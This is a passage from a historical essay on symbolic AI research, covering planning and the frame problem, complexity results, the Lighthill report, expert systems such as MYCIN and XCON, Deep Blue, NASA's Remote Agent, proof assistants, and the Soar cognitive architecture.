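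The obvious remedy is to assume that everything stays the same unless something changes it, but this assumption proved hard to state correctly. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott gave an example in which someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots. The leading logical methods allowed the conclusion that the gun had become unloaded during the wait and the victim had survived, because this involved only one unexpected change, just as the victim's death did.

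In 1991, Raymond Reiter published a solution to the frame problem that works in many cases. For each fact, the programmer writes one statement listing every action that can change it. In the example above, 200 such statements, plus 50 about when each action is possible, replace the original 10,000. This largely solves the problem when the designer knows all the actions and their effects, but it doesn't help a program predict what will happen when it drops an unfamiliar object.

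### What complexity theory added

In the 1970s, mathematicians began to explain why these searches took so long. Stephen Cook studied satisfiability, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each variable in a set of logical conditions so that all the conditions hold. With 50 variables there are about 10^15 combinations. In 1971 Cook proved that a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A year later, Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems, including several in scheduling and routing, were equally hard in this sense. Few computer scientists believe that a fast method exists for any of them.

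Planning is probably harder still, because the plan itself can be extremely long. A world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. In the early 1990s Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. This is true even if every action has at most two conditions and two effects.

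These results rule out a general planner that is fast on every problem, unless most experts are wrong about the underlying mathematics. They don't rule out general intelligence, because people can't solve every planning problem quickly either. An intelligent planner can often accept a good plan instead of the best one. For example, finding the shortest way to rearrange several towers of blocks is hard in Cook's sense, but anyone can put the misplaced blocks on the table and then build the new towers from the bottom up. Each misplaced block has to move at least once, and this method moves it at most twice, so the plan is never more than twice as long as the best one.

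### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the failure of general methods became a public funding issue. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The largest groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex, and Edinburgh was pressing for a DEC-10, an American computer that most US AI researchers used. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) says the council seems to have been worried about costs. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill for an independent opinion. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids and had no background in AI.

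Lighthill may have been less independent than the council suggested. Agar (2020) argues in *What is science for?* that the council steered him towards its own expectations from the start. Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Neither point refutes his technical argument, but both help explain why he gave so little weight to research with no immediate use.

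Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it with several replies as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). He divided the field into three categories:

- A, advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures;
- C, computer models of the brain and nervous system;
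- B, the "bridge" between them, which he also called building robots.

By "robots" he meant machines or programs that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, so he included SHRDLU.

Lighthill thought categories A and C had clear aims and some respectable results. He judged B mainly by what it gave to the other two, and found that it had contributed very little. He argued that programs succeeded only if their designers built in a great deal of knowledge about one subject. His best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements and relied on detailed chemistry. General programs ran into the combinatorial explosion, which quickly cancelled out any gain from faster computers. He concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever", and he expected the field to split within 25 years as researchers in A and C joined engineering,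 psychology and biology.

Lighthill took SHRDLU seriously as a possible counterexample. He called Winograd's thesis exceptionally good and acknowledged that it had revived some researchers' hopes for a unified field. But it took a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a tabletop. He expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the same methods to a much wider world.

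His pessimism about general programs before 2000 was justified, but some of his other judgements were not. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach, but banks and post offices were using it in the 1990s. His comparison with ordinary engineering was also lopsided. He praised an automatic landing system for aircraft that had to fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy replied that the system used radio signals to find a straight, clear runway, whereas one landing on an unprepared dirt strip would have to notice the potholes and cows.

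McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* made a more basic objection. Lighthill had left no place for the study of problem solving itself, apart from its uses and from how brains do it, which McCarthy considered the main work of AI. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, made the same point in the printed report and proposed that the B in category B should stand for "basic research". If they were right, category B should not have been judged by whether it had helped industry or biology, at least in the short run.

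McCarthy also disputed Lighthill's reading of the technical record. He wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it. Lighthill had treated the need for detailed knowledge as a disappointment, but McCarthy saw how to represent such knowledge in a computer as the central research problem. Most researchers thought they had to make progress on that problem before machines could acquire knowledge for themselves.

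But McCarthy accepted much of the case against the general methods. He wrote that their inventors had believed any knowledge or problem-solving skill would fit into GPS or a later system called PLANNER, and that this belief had led to published predictions that failed. He expected someone to find an adequate general scheme eventually, and asked inventors to be more guarded in the meantime. He also complained that researchers often announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked. He called AI "only moderately successful". The two men therefore disagreed less about the results so far than about whether the research was worth continuing.

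In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London, billed as *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. In the recording (AIAI, University of Edinburgh, *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution*, 2017), Lighthill faces McCarthy, Donald Michie of Edinburgh and the psychologist Richard Gregory. McCarthy's notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), begin with the claim that AI studies intellectual mechanisms apart from their applications.

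McCarthy later recalled an exchange that the broadcast left out. He had pointed out that physicists had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids, for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. Researchers kept studying it and made considerable advances. The story comes from only one side of the debate, but if it is accurate, Lighthill set a very demanding standard for continuing difficult research.

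The Lighthill Report badly damaged AI's standing in Britain. The introduction to its online edition describes a massive loss of confidence among academics and at the council, which lasted almost a decade. AI research continued, but nobody attempted another major programme until a review meeting in September 1982 led to the AI part of Alvey. Its organisers called that part "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", which avoided the words "artificial intelligence".

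### STRIPS and planning in stages

Meanwhile, American researchers had begun to repair some of GPS's faults. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built the planner STRIPS at SRI in 1971 for the robot Shakey. STRIPS used resolution to check what was true in a given state, and GPS's method of reducing differences to choose actions. The chapter *Problem Solving* traces a line from GPS through STRIPS to later planners and to Soar, Newell's successor to GPS.

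STRIPS describes each action by the conditions it requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. To push a box from the window to the door, the robot must be beside the box and the box must be by the window. Afterwards the program deletes "the box is by the window", adds "the box is by the door" and updates the robot's position in the same way. It leaves all other facts unchanged. In the imaginary world of 50 actions and 200 facts, the programmer has to list only the 200 changes. This handles the frame problem as long as the list is complete. If there is a cup on the box, for example, the programmer must have anticipated that pushing the box also moves the cup.

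STRIPS still tended to deal with one goal at a time, which fails when goals interfere. Suppose block C is on block A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the planner first puts A on B, it has to take A off again before it can put B on C. If it first puts B on C, A is trapped under both. The best plan switches between the two goals by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Planners of the mid-1970s, such as Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH, handled such cases by leaving the order of steps open until they conflicted.

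Sacerdoti also addressed the combinatorial explosion directly. His ABSTRIPS of 1974 first made a rough plan that satisfied only the conditions hardest to change, and then filled in the details. For example, it worked out which rooms a robot would pass through before working out how to open the doors. Each stage of the rough plan is a known point on the route, like the halfway point in the calculation above.

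ABSTRIPS still relied partly on a person to rank the conditions. By the early 1990s, Craig Knoblock's program ALPINE could work out such levels from the description of the actions. The chapter *Empirical Results* reports that in the Tower of Hanoi this cut the search from exponential to linear, so the time to find a plan grew in proportion to the plan's length. ALPINE also produced useful levels in several more complicated domains. In effect, it automatically found the kind of ranking that Ernst had needed to give GPS. But not every problem divides neatly into levels, and a bad division can make the planner produce many rough plans that fail when it adds the details.

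### Where the hard problems are

In 1991 Peter Cheeseman, Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor asked how often the worst cases of complexity theory occur. They generated large numbers of random examples of problems that are hard in the worst case, such as colouring a map with a limited number of colours, and found that most were easy to solve. The hard ones clustered near a boundary between kinds of examples that almost always have a solution and kinds that almost never do.

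David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque found the same pattern in satisfiability a year later. Fifty variables, each true or false, have about 10^15 combinations of values. A random condition on three of the variables, such as "P is true, or Q is false, or R is true", rules out one-eighth of them. With 100 such conditions, nearly two billion combinations remain on average, and a program soon finds one. With 400 conditions there is almost certainly no solution, and a program usually runs into contradictions early. The hardest problems have about 4.3 conditions per variable, or 215 conditions for 50 variables, and roughly half the problems with that ratio have a solution.

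Cook's theorem is about the worst case, so this discovery didn't contradict it, but it did weaken the argument that the theorem made such problems hopeless in practice. Real problems aren't random, so researchers had to try solving them to find out whether they fell in the easy regions.

### Planning by satisfiability

In 1992, Henry Kautz and Selman proposed that a computer could treat planning as a satisfiability problem. The program first fixes a length for the plan, say 20 steps. It creates a variable for each fact at each moment and for each action at each step, then writes conditions that connect them. If the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is met, the actions marked true are the plan. If not, the program tries a longer plan.

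The choice of variables greatly affects the size of the problem. With ten blocks there are 100 facts about what each block is resting on, so a plan of 20 steps needs 2,100 variables for the facts at its 21 moments. The 900 possible moves at each step add 18,000 more. Describing each move with three smaller statements (which block, from where, to where) reduces those 18,000 to 640. The conditions also have to say what stays the same, so the frame problem returns as the problem of how to write these conditions compactly.

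In 1996 Kautz and Selman solved hard planning problems many times faster than the best planners of the day by combining carefully chosen descriptions of the problems with a search method called Walksat. Walksat starts with random values for the variables, picks a condition that fails, changes one of the variables in that condition and repeats. Daniel Weld reported in a 1999 survey of planning that Kautz and Selman's next program, Blackbox, took six minutes to find a 105-action plan for delivering packages in a world with 10^16 possible states.

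Better hardware can't explain the program's success on delivery problems. With ten choices at each step, even a computer a million times faster gets only six steps further by blind search. Delivery problems do have a helpful structure, since moving one package rarely undoes the delivery of another. The program benefited from this structure without anyone having to write a special method for delivering packages.

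### More general, or only faster?

In one respect these planners were no more general than GPS. GPS already accepted any problem that a person could describe as states, operators and a goal, and Blackbox needed much the same description. Both relied on the description being complete and on actions always having the expected results. Neither could examine a scene, such as a kitchen, and identify the relevant objects.

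Generality increased in other ways. Ernst had to supply differences and a ranking for each task. STRIPS needed only the conditions and effects of each action, ALPINE could find its own levels of abstraction, and Blackbox automatically translated an ordinary list of actions into logical conditions, so the person preparing a new task had less to do. A method also becomes more general in practice when it becomes fast enough to use on a wider range of problems, even if it could already have solved them in principle given enough time.

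Satisfiability methods spread beyond planning too. By the end of the 1990s, engineers were using them to look for faults in computer chip designs, and an improvement in the search could help with both planning and chip design. This transfer counts against the claim that general search made no progress after the 1960s. However, the programs themselves carried nothing over from one problem to the next, so Blackbox had no more information about deliveries after finding a thousand delivery plans than it had at the beginning.

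## What specialised programs achieved, and how much carried over to other tasks

Since 1965, a group at Stanford had been filling its programs with knowledge of a single subject, the opposite of the approach taken by general planners such as Blackbox. Its first program was DENDRAL. Lighthill had treated DENDRAL's dependence on detailed chemistry as a sign of AI's limits, but its builders thought it worked because of that dependence.

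### The argument for knowledge

Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a program's power comes mainly from specialist knowledge, and only secondarily from how general its reasoning method is. He pointed out that human experts are specialists too. A chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist, and skill in one subject helps little in another. He also thought that experts couldn't easily put much of their knowledge into words, so someone had to draw it out by working through many specific cases with them. He called this work "knowledge engineering".

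This is a good argument about expert performance, but it leaves out the ability to learn other subjects, which matters for general intelligence. Unlike the chess master, a program with hand-written chess knowledge couldn't learn algebra, however well it played.

DENDRAL worked out the structure of a molecule from the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules apart and measures the pieces. It first looked for patterns in the readings that suggested particular groups of atoms. It then generated the structures that contained those groups, predicted the readings each structure would produce, and ranked the structures by how well the predictions matched the actual readings.

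In one case, knowledge of mass spectrometry alone would have left more than 1.25 million possible structures. When the group added a simple theory of a second instrument, which measures nuclear magnetic resonance, only the correct structure remained. A faster computer would only have produced the same candidates sooner. Feigenbaum reports dozens of similar cases.

DENDRAL could generate structures for any molecule, but it matched human experts at interpreting instrument data only for the few families of molecules whose rules chemists had supplied. Within those families, it was usually faster and more accurate than the experts. Chemists at Stanford and in industry used it for their own research.

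The group also tried to automate collecting the rules. Its program Meta-DENDRAL took molecules of known structure and searched for rules that connected their structures to their readings. It rediscovered rules that experts had already given DENDRAL. It also found new ones for a family of ringed molecules that chemists didn't yet fully understand, and a chemistry journal published the results in 1976. The program learned from data, although people had fixed the form its rules could take.

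### One MYCIN rule

MYCIN, which the Stanford group began in 1972, recommended antibiotics for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. Its original version had 200 rules, according to Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, and by 1978 it had almost 500. van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints Rule 036, which has three conditions:

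1. The organism is Gram-negative, which means that it doesn't hold a standard laboratory dye.
2. It is shaped like a rod.
3. It is anaerobic, so it grows without oxygen.

If all three hold, there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that the organism is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that an expert attached to the rule.

MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it collected every rule with a conclusion about identity and checked each rule's conditions. If it had no value for a condition, it looked for other rules that could supply one, and if those failed, it prompted the doctor for the value. GPS set subgoals in a similar way, but MYCIN's medical rules kept its search short.

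For example, suppose the laboratory is sure about the stain and the shape, but the certainty that the organism is anaerobic is only 0.7. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three values, 0.7, and multiplies it by the rule's 0.6 to get 0.42. If another rule also points to *Bacteroides*, with a strength of 0.3, MYCIN closes 30 per cent of the remaining gap to certainty:

0.42 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.594

If a third rule counts against *Bacteroides* with a strength of −0.4, the total falls:

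(0.594 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.32

MYCIN ignored anything at or below 0.2, so *Bacteroides* stays on the list.

MYCIN's certainty factors aren't probabilities. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by the program's developers, explains that experts often gave a dangerous organism extra weight so that MYCIN wouldn't overlook it. The formula for combining rules also overcounts overlapping evidence. Ten rules with a strength of 0.2 combine to give 0.89, even if all ten are based on the same symptom. The developers knew about such problems but left the formula alone because the problems did little harm in MYCIN's field.

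In 1979 two members of the project, William Clancey and Greg Cooper, tested how much the exact certainty factors mattered by rounding them in all the rules and rerunning ten meningitis cases. When they rounded to the nearest 0.2, the recommended drugs stayed the same in every case. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the drugs changed in only three. One reason the drugs changed less often is that a single antibiotic often works against several organisms. The result fits Feigenbaum's view that the content of the rules mattered more than the method for combining them.

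### The blinded evaluation of 1979

The same ten meningitis cases came from a comparison of MYCIN with human doctors, described in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* by Yu, Fagan and colleagues. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose the cases, all of them difficult, from a county hospital's records. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student read a summary of each case and prescribed drugs. MYCIN received the same summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

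Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They didn't know who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. Each prescriber therefore received 80 ratings:

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 62.5% |
| Research fellow | 48 | 60% |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 | 57.5% |
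| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 | 55.5% |
| Resident | 36 | 45% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

MYCIN's lead of two ratings over the best specialist is too small to mean much, especially with only ten cases. The judges also disagreed. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the judges would have done, but the other four rejected it because they wanted a second drug too. Still, the trial is strong evidence that MYCIN could choose drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists. It never missed a treatable infection, and it prescribed more selectively than the doctors who had treated the patients. Those doctors gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

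However, a person had already done part of MYCIN's work by examining the patient, noticing the important signs and writing them down in the summary. GPS had also relied on a description that a person had prepared. MYCIN never entered routine hospital use, partly because doctors had to type answers to dozens of questions.

### Refilling the engine

MYCIN's builders had kept the medical rules separate from the program that applied them, so in principle they could replace those rules with rules for another subject. William van Melle began to test this in 1974 with the horn of a Pontiac car. He turned the service manual's instructions into fifteen rules, and the program could then diagnose a broken horn. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* reports that the test also exposed some shortcuts, such as a few places where the supposedly general code used "organism" to mean "cause".

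Van Melle developed the emptied program into EMYCIN, short for "Essential MYCIN". Several groups then filled it with new rules. The three best-described results are PUFF, SACON and CLOT:

| Program | Task | Rules | Reported effort | Reported test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUFF | diagnose lung disorders | 55 | under 50 hours with the expert, plus programming | about 90–100% agreement with an expert on 150 new cases |
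| SACON | choose a method for analysing a structure | 170 | about four person-months | none |
| CLOT | diagnose bleeding disorders | 63 | about 60 person-hours | none |

SACON is the best test of transfer because it had nothing to do with medicine. It advised engineers on setting up a complicated program that simulated the stresses on bridges, aircraft and other structures. In one demonstration, it asked about the size, material and expected load of a Boeing 747 wing, then recommended a type of analysis and a list of settings. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, found that the engine needed no significant reprogramming. The medical bias that remained was mostly in the wording of its questions and advice. SACON didn't need certainty factors, so its builders left them unused.

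Its builders still had to write all the engineering knowledge from scratch, deciding which facts mattered, what questions to ask and how one conclusion should lead to another. The first 170 rules took about four hours each. CLOT's rules took about one hour each, probably partly because the tools were better. But CLOT's knowledge came from a third-year medical student, and no specialist had refined it, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

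EMYCIN was also limited to one kind of task. *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs* (van Melle, 1979) presents it as a tool for building programs that give advice. It suited problems in which a program could ask questions and choose among answers an expert had listed in advance, but it would have been little use for steering a robot or proving a theorem.

MYCIN's engine worked in a new field, but its rules were inadequate for a new task within medicine. Clancey tried to use them in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. One rule barred tetracycline for children under eight but didn't explain that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. A student needs that reason to understand the rule, and a doctor who knows it can decide when to make an exception. Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* concludes that such rules leave out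 the models of disease and the strategy behind them.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

XCON, the expert system that John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon built for DEC, did more routine work than MYCIN, and DEC used it every day. Customers could order DEC's computers in a huge number of combinations, so somebody had to check that each order was complete and work out where every board, cable and cabinet should go. DEC began using XCON for this in 1980, and it grew from about 750 rules then to about 3,300 four years later. By 1986 it had processed some 80,000 orders, and a common estimate put the savings at $25 million a year.

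XCON avoided the combinatorial explosion by dividing the job into a fixed series of stages. At each stage its rules were nearly always enough to pick the right next step, so it rarely had to undo anything. This worked because McDermott and DEC's engineers had found a good order for the stages.

The program was of no use outside DEC, but it was written in OPS5, a general rule language developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, which programmers used for many other expert systems. Later tools, including NASA's CLIPS, also used OPS5's fast method for finding the rules that apply at a given moment.

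The engineers' experience also carried over, with changes. McDermott and his colleagues later helped to build VT, which designed lifts for Westinghouse. XCON's method of always moving forwards wasn't enough for this, because a larger motor may need stronger supports, which may in turn affect other parts. VT therefore had to go back and revise its earlier choices.

### Deep Blue

In 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It won two games, lost one and drew three.

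Deep Blue combined a large search with a great deal of chess knowledge. Its 480 special-purpose chips could together examine up to 200 million positions a second. For each position at the end of a line of play, it calculated a score from thousands of features, such as king safety. It then chose the move that led to the best score it could force against good play. Grandmasters helped prepare its openings and adjust its scoring.

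Almost all of this machine was useful only for chess, because the rules of the game were built into its chips. The search method was more general. It relied on alpha-beta pruning, a technique from the early years of AI for skipping moves that can't affect the final choice. In 1997 a program called Logistello used the same kind of search to beat the world champion at Othello, 6–0.

The method worked badly for Go. A typical Go position has about 250 possible moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody knew how to write a good formula for scoring Go positions. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave one of the leading Go programs a head start of 29 stones and still won. How well the method carried over from chess to another board game therefore depended on whether people could supply the right knowledge of that game. The engineers had also gained experience in designing fast search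 chips, but this did not make any machine more general.

### NASA's Remote Agent

Remote Agent needed a wider range of abilities. In May 1999 it controlled the NASA spacecraft Deep Space 1 for more than a day. One part of the software planned activities, another carried them out, and a third, called Livingstone, diagnosed faults. Ground staff gave it goals instead of detailed commands and simulated several failures to test it. On 21 May, in a message that Menzies reprints, Remote Agent reported that it could no longer use some thrusters for one kind of turn and was searching for another way to steer.

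On the second day of the test, a timing error left the software waiting for a signal that had already passed, and it failed to turn off the main engine. The ground team stopped the experiment, then completed the remaining objectives in a second run.

Livingstone avoided one of MYCIN's weaknesses by using a model of how each part behaved when it worked and when it failed, rather than rules that led straight from symptoms to causes. Twenty valves that may each be working, stuck open or stuck closed have about 3.5 billion possible combinations of states, too many for anyone to write a rule for each. Livingstone needed only one description of a valve and a diagram of the connections to search for the most likely combination of faults that explained the readings.

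This design made the software easier to reuse. A successor to Livingstone ran on the NASA satellite Earth Observing-1 in 2004. That year, a descendant of the planner also helped ground staff schedule the work of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Engineers had to describe each new spacecraft or rover, but they could keep much of the method and some of the code. The software transferred to new tasks better than XCON or Deep Blue did, though all of those tasks were in spaceflight.

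### Do solved subproblems add up?

One view is that specialised programs do count as progress, and that people overlook it because they stop calling a technique AI once it works, a tendency known as the "AI effect". Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler described intelligence as whatever machines hadn't done yet. Menzies gives the example of programs that read electrocardiograms, which by 2003 were good enough for routine use. He also lists inventions from AI laboratories, including time-sharing, object-oriented programming and software for symbolic mathematics.

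The AI effect is a good reply to the claim that AI research produced nothing useful, but a much weaker reply to the claim that machines came no closer to general intelligence. A program for reading electrocardiograms was already narrow when people still called it AI. Some of the inventions on Menzies's list, such as the laser printer, show only that AI laboratories employed good engineers.

Pennachin and Goertzel accept that narrow work contributes something, but think researchers overestimate how much. In their view, the best way to build an ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside a whole mind. They report that when they tried to combine ideas from several branches of AI in Novamente, they had to reinvent most of them. They were promoting their own integrated design, so their experience needs support from other cases.

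Some methods suited a specialised program but not a more general one. Deep Blue had the rules of chess wired into its chips, which works very well for building a chess player but is useless for giving chess skill to a machine that also has to do other things. MYCIN's certainty factors are a less obvious example. They worked well when the program only had to choose drugs that covered several likely organisms, but they would have been much less reliable in a larger system that had to pick the single most likely explanation.

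Remote Agent is partly a counterexample, because its engineers combined three components that used different techniques. But each component had its own description of the spacecraft, and the engineers had to keep these descriptions consistent. Doing so may be manageable for one spacecraft whose designers have complete drawings, but it would be far harder for a machine that had to deal with kitchens, contracts and illnesses.

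The expert systems support the case for accumulation most strongly on methods and tools, since EMYCIN saved each new team the work of building an engine. The time needed to add separate subjects wasn't hopeless either. At SACON's rate of four hours a rule, a thousand subjects with 200 rules each would take 800,000 hours, or about 400 person-years. The case is weakest on combining subjects, because the result would be a thousand separate advisers. If a patient had both a lung disorder and a bleeding disorder, PUFF and CLOT couldn't use each other's conclusions unless somebody wrote more rules to connect them, and a thousand subjects form almost 500,000 pairs that might need such rules.

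In these cases, methods carried over to other tasks much more easily than knowledge did, and a person nearly always had to do the transferring. The cases can't prove Pennachin and Goertzel right, because nobody had a complete artificial mind to compare with the separate parts.

### Specialised programs as tools

A general program can also use a specialised one without incorporating it, much as a person uses a calculator. Nilsson predicted this in 1995. The clearest example is now the history of proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language.

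In 1967 the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, a language in which people could write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check. It was laborious to use. In the 1970s Bert Jutting translated an entire textbook on the foundations of arithmetic and analysis into Automath, and had to spell out many steps that the book's author had left to the reader.

Robin Milner began a system called LCF at Stanford in the early 1970s and redesigned it at Edinburgh. In the Edinburgh version, only a small core of trusted code could label a statement as a theorem. One of its functions took the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and returned the theorem "B". Users could write any proof-search program around this core. A bad search program might fail to find a proof, but it couldn't produce a false theorem unless the core contained an error.

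Milner's design spread to later proof assistants, including HOL and Isabelle. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem in another system, Coq, which also had a small trusted core. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, with a small core and a language based partly on ideas from Automath. Volunteers built a large shared library of mathematics for it. These systems could handle many branches of mathematics, but people still had to supply most of the ideas.

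Learned models later took over much of that work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose AI model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach, but Claude was far ahead of him by the end.

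The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude, the learned model, did much of the creative work of finding the proof. Lean, the symbolic checker, contributed no ideas about prime numbers, but it verified that every step followed from the ones before. People still had to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, since Lean can check only the statement it receives.

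This success counts against dismissing de Bruijn's and Milner's work as a dead end, but it doesn't make Automath or LCF an early form of general intelligence. Claude's broad abilities came from learning, and neither man designed a system that could learn. Proof checkers have also helped to train learned models. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, announced in 2024, by having it attempt proofs in Lean and rewarding the ones that passed.

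Mathematicians would have struggled to trust a proof of this size without a checker. At one line a second, day and night, a person would need more than six months to read its 17 million lines. A version with only 76,000 lines appeared five days after the original release. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked both versions by computer and confirmed them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

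## What the attempts at a general architecture achieved: Soar, ACT-R, Cyc and behaviour-based robots

Most AI researchers after 1970 built specialised programs, but a few tried to build a single system that could do every kind of task. Their results matter more than XCON's or Deep Blue's for judging the claim of little progress, because these researchers were aiming at general intelligence. Newell made the best-known argument for this approach in 1973, although he addressed it to psychologists.

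### Newell's complaint

Newell's *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* comments on a group of psychology papers. He thought they were excellent but worried that such papers would never add up to a theory of the mind. Psychologists had found many separate effects (he listed 59 after a few minutes' thought) and studied them by asking either-or questions, such as whether the mind handles several items one at a time or all at once. These questions never seemed to be settled. For example, people who hear a different series of items in each ear find it easier to report one ear's items and then the other's than to report them in pairs. Psychologists had written hundreds of papers about this, and while Newell was preparing his comments he found a new one with yet another explanation.

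Newell thought part of the trouble was that people can do the same task in many ways. In a memory experiment, one person may silently repeat the words while another makes up a story about them. A theory therefore has to cover how people choose and order their mental steps, which he called the control structure. Otherwise its defenders can explain away almost any result by assuming that people used a different method. One of his remedies was to write a single program that could follow the instructions for many different experiments. This became the idea behind the cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes in which only the knowledge changes from task to task.

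Newell didn't think AI had the same problem. He wrote that it had "the ingredients of accumulation", because new programs did everything their predecessors had done and more, and gave SHRDLU as an example. That was too generous, since nobody managed to extend SHRDLU far beyond its blocks, and the expert systems that followed were as separate from each other as the psychologists' experiments. Within ten years Newell was applying his remedy to AI as well.

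### How Soar makes a decision

Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began work on the architecture Soar in 1982. In *SOAR* (1987), they wrote that the architecture should eventually work on the full range of tasks, use the full range of methods, and learn about every aspect of what it did. Like GPS, Soar treated each task as a search through possible states. It stored all its long-term knowledge as if-then rules, but no rule could choose an action by itself.

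The eight puzzle shows how this works. Eight numbered tiles sit on a three-by-three board, and the player slides them through the one empty cell until they are in the right order. Soar repeats a decision cycle with two phases:

1. All the rules that match the current situation fire together, and this continues until no rule has anything to add. A rule can propose a move or record a preference, such as "reject this move" or "this move is better than that one".
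2. A fixed procedure reads the preferences and makes the choice they support.

If one rule proposes three moves and other rules reject two of them, Soar makes the remaining move. But if all three are acceptable and no rule ranks one above another, Soar reaches an impasse. Impasses also occur when preferences contradict each other, when the rules reject every option, and when no rule can carry out the chosen step. Soar then automatically sets a subgoal to resolve the impasse. To break a tie, it can simulate each move and score the results. If it has no rule for scoring them, it reaches another impasse and sets another subgoal. The programmer therefore doesn't have to predict where the program will need a subgoal.

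When Soar resolves an impasse, it saves the result as a new rule, a process called chunking. It traces which facts the result depended on, makes those facts the conditions of the rule, and replaces the names of particular objects with variables. Suppose Soar has calculated that a move scores 1 because it puts a tile in its correct place. The calculation did not use the tile's number, so the new rule applies to all eight tiles. Next time, Soar can score such a move without setting a subgoal.

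In one eight-puzzle problem, Soar examined 20 positions with learning switched off and 15 with it on, because rules it learned early in the attempt helped it later. On a second attempt it examined only 10. When it first practised on a different arrangement of tiles, it examined 16 in the original problem, which shows transfer, but only between two versions of one puzzle.

Soar was also more flexible than GPS, which had one main method. Soar's developers got it to use about thirty general methods, usually by adding a few independent rules. For example, if Soar has a way to compare positions and a rule that prefers moves leading to better ones, it works step by step towards the goal without a separate program.

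### R1-Soar

In *R1-Soar*, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1985) tested whether a general architecture could do an expert system's job. They chose XCON, which researchers usually called R1, and its author, John McDermott, joined them. The first version of R1-Soar covered about 16 per cent of XCON's work and a later one about 25 per cent, including the difficult task of assigning modules to positions inside the computer.

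The team gave Soar the physical steps for assembling a computer and the constraints on a valid design. They then varied how much advice it had about which step to choose. Laird and colleagues give the results for one small order, measured in decision cycles:

| Rules of advice | Total rules | Cycles without learning | Cycles while learning | Rules learned | Cycles on repeating the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
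| 0 | 232 | 1,731 | 485 | 59 | 7 |
| 2 | 234 | 243 | 111 | 14 | 7 |
| 10 | 242 | 150 | 90 | 12 | 7 |

XCON did very little searching, so it had few other ways to solve a problem that its rules didn't cover. R1-Soar could work out an answer from the basic steps, use expert advice if it had any, and turn its own search into new rules. No earlier expert system combined these abilities as neatly.

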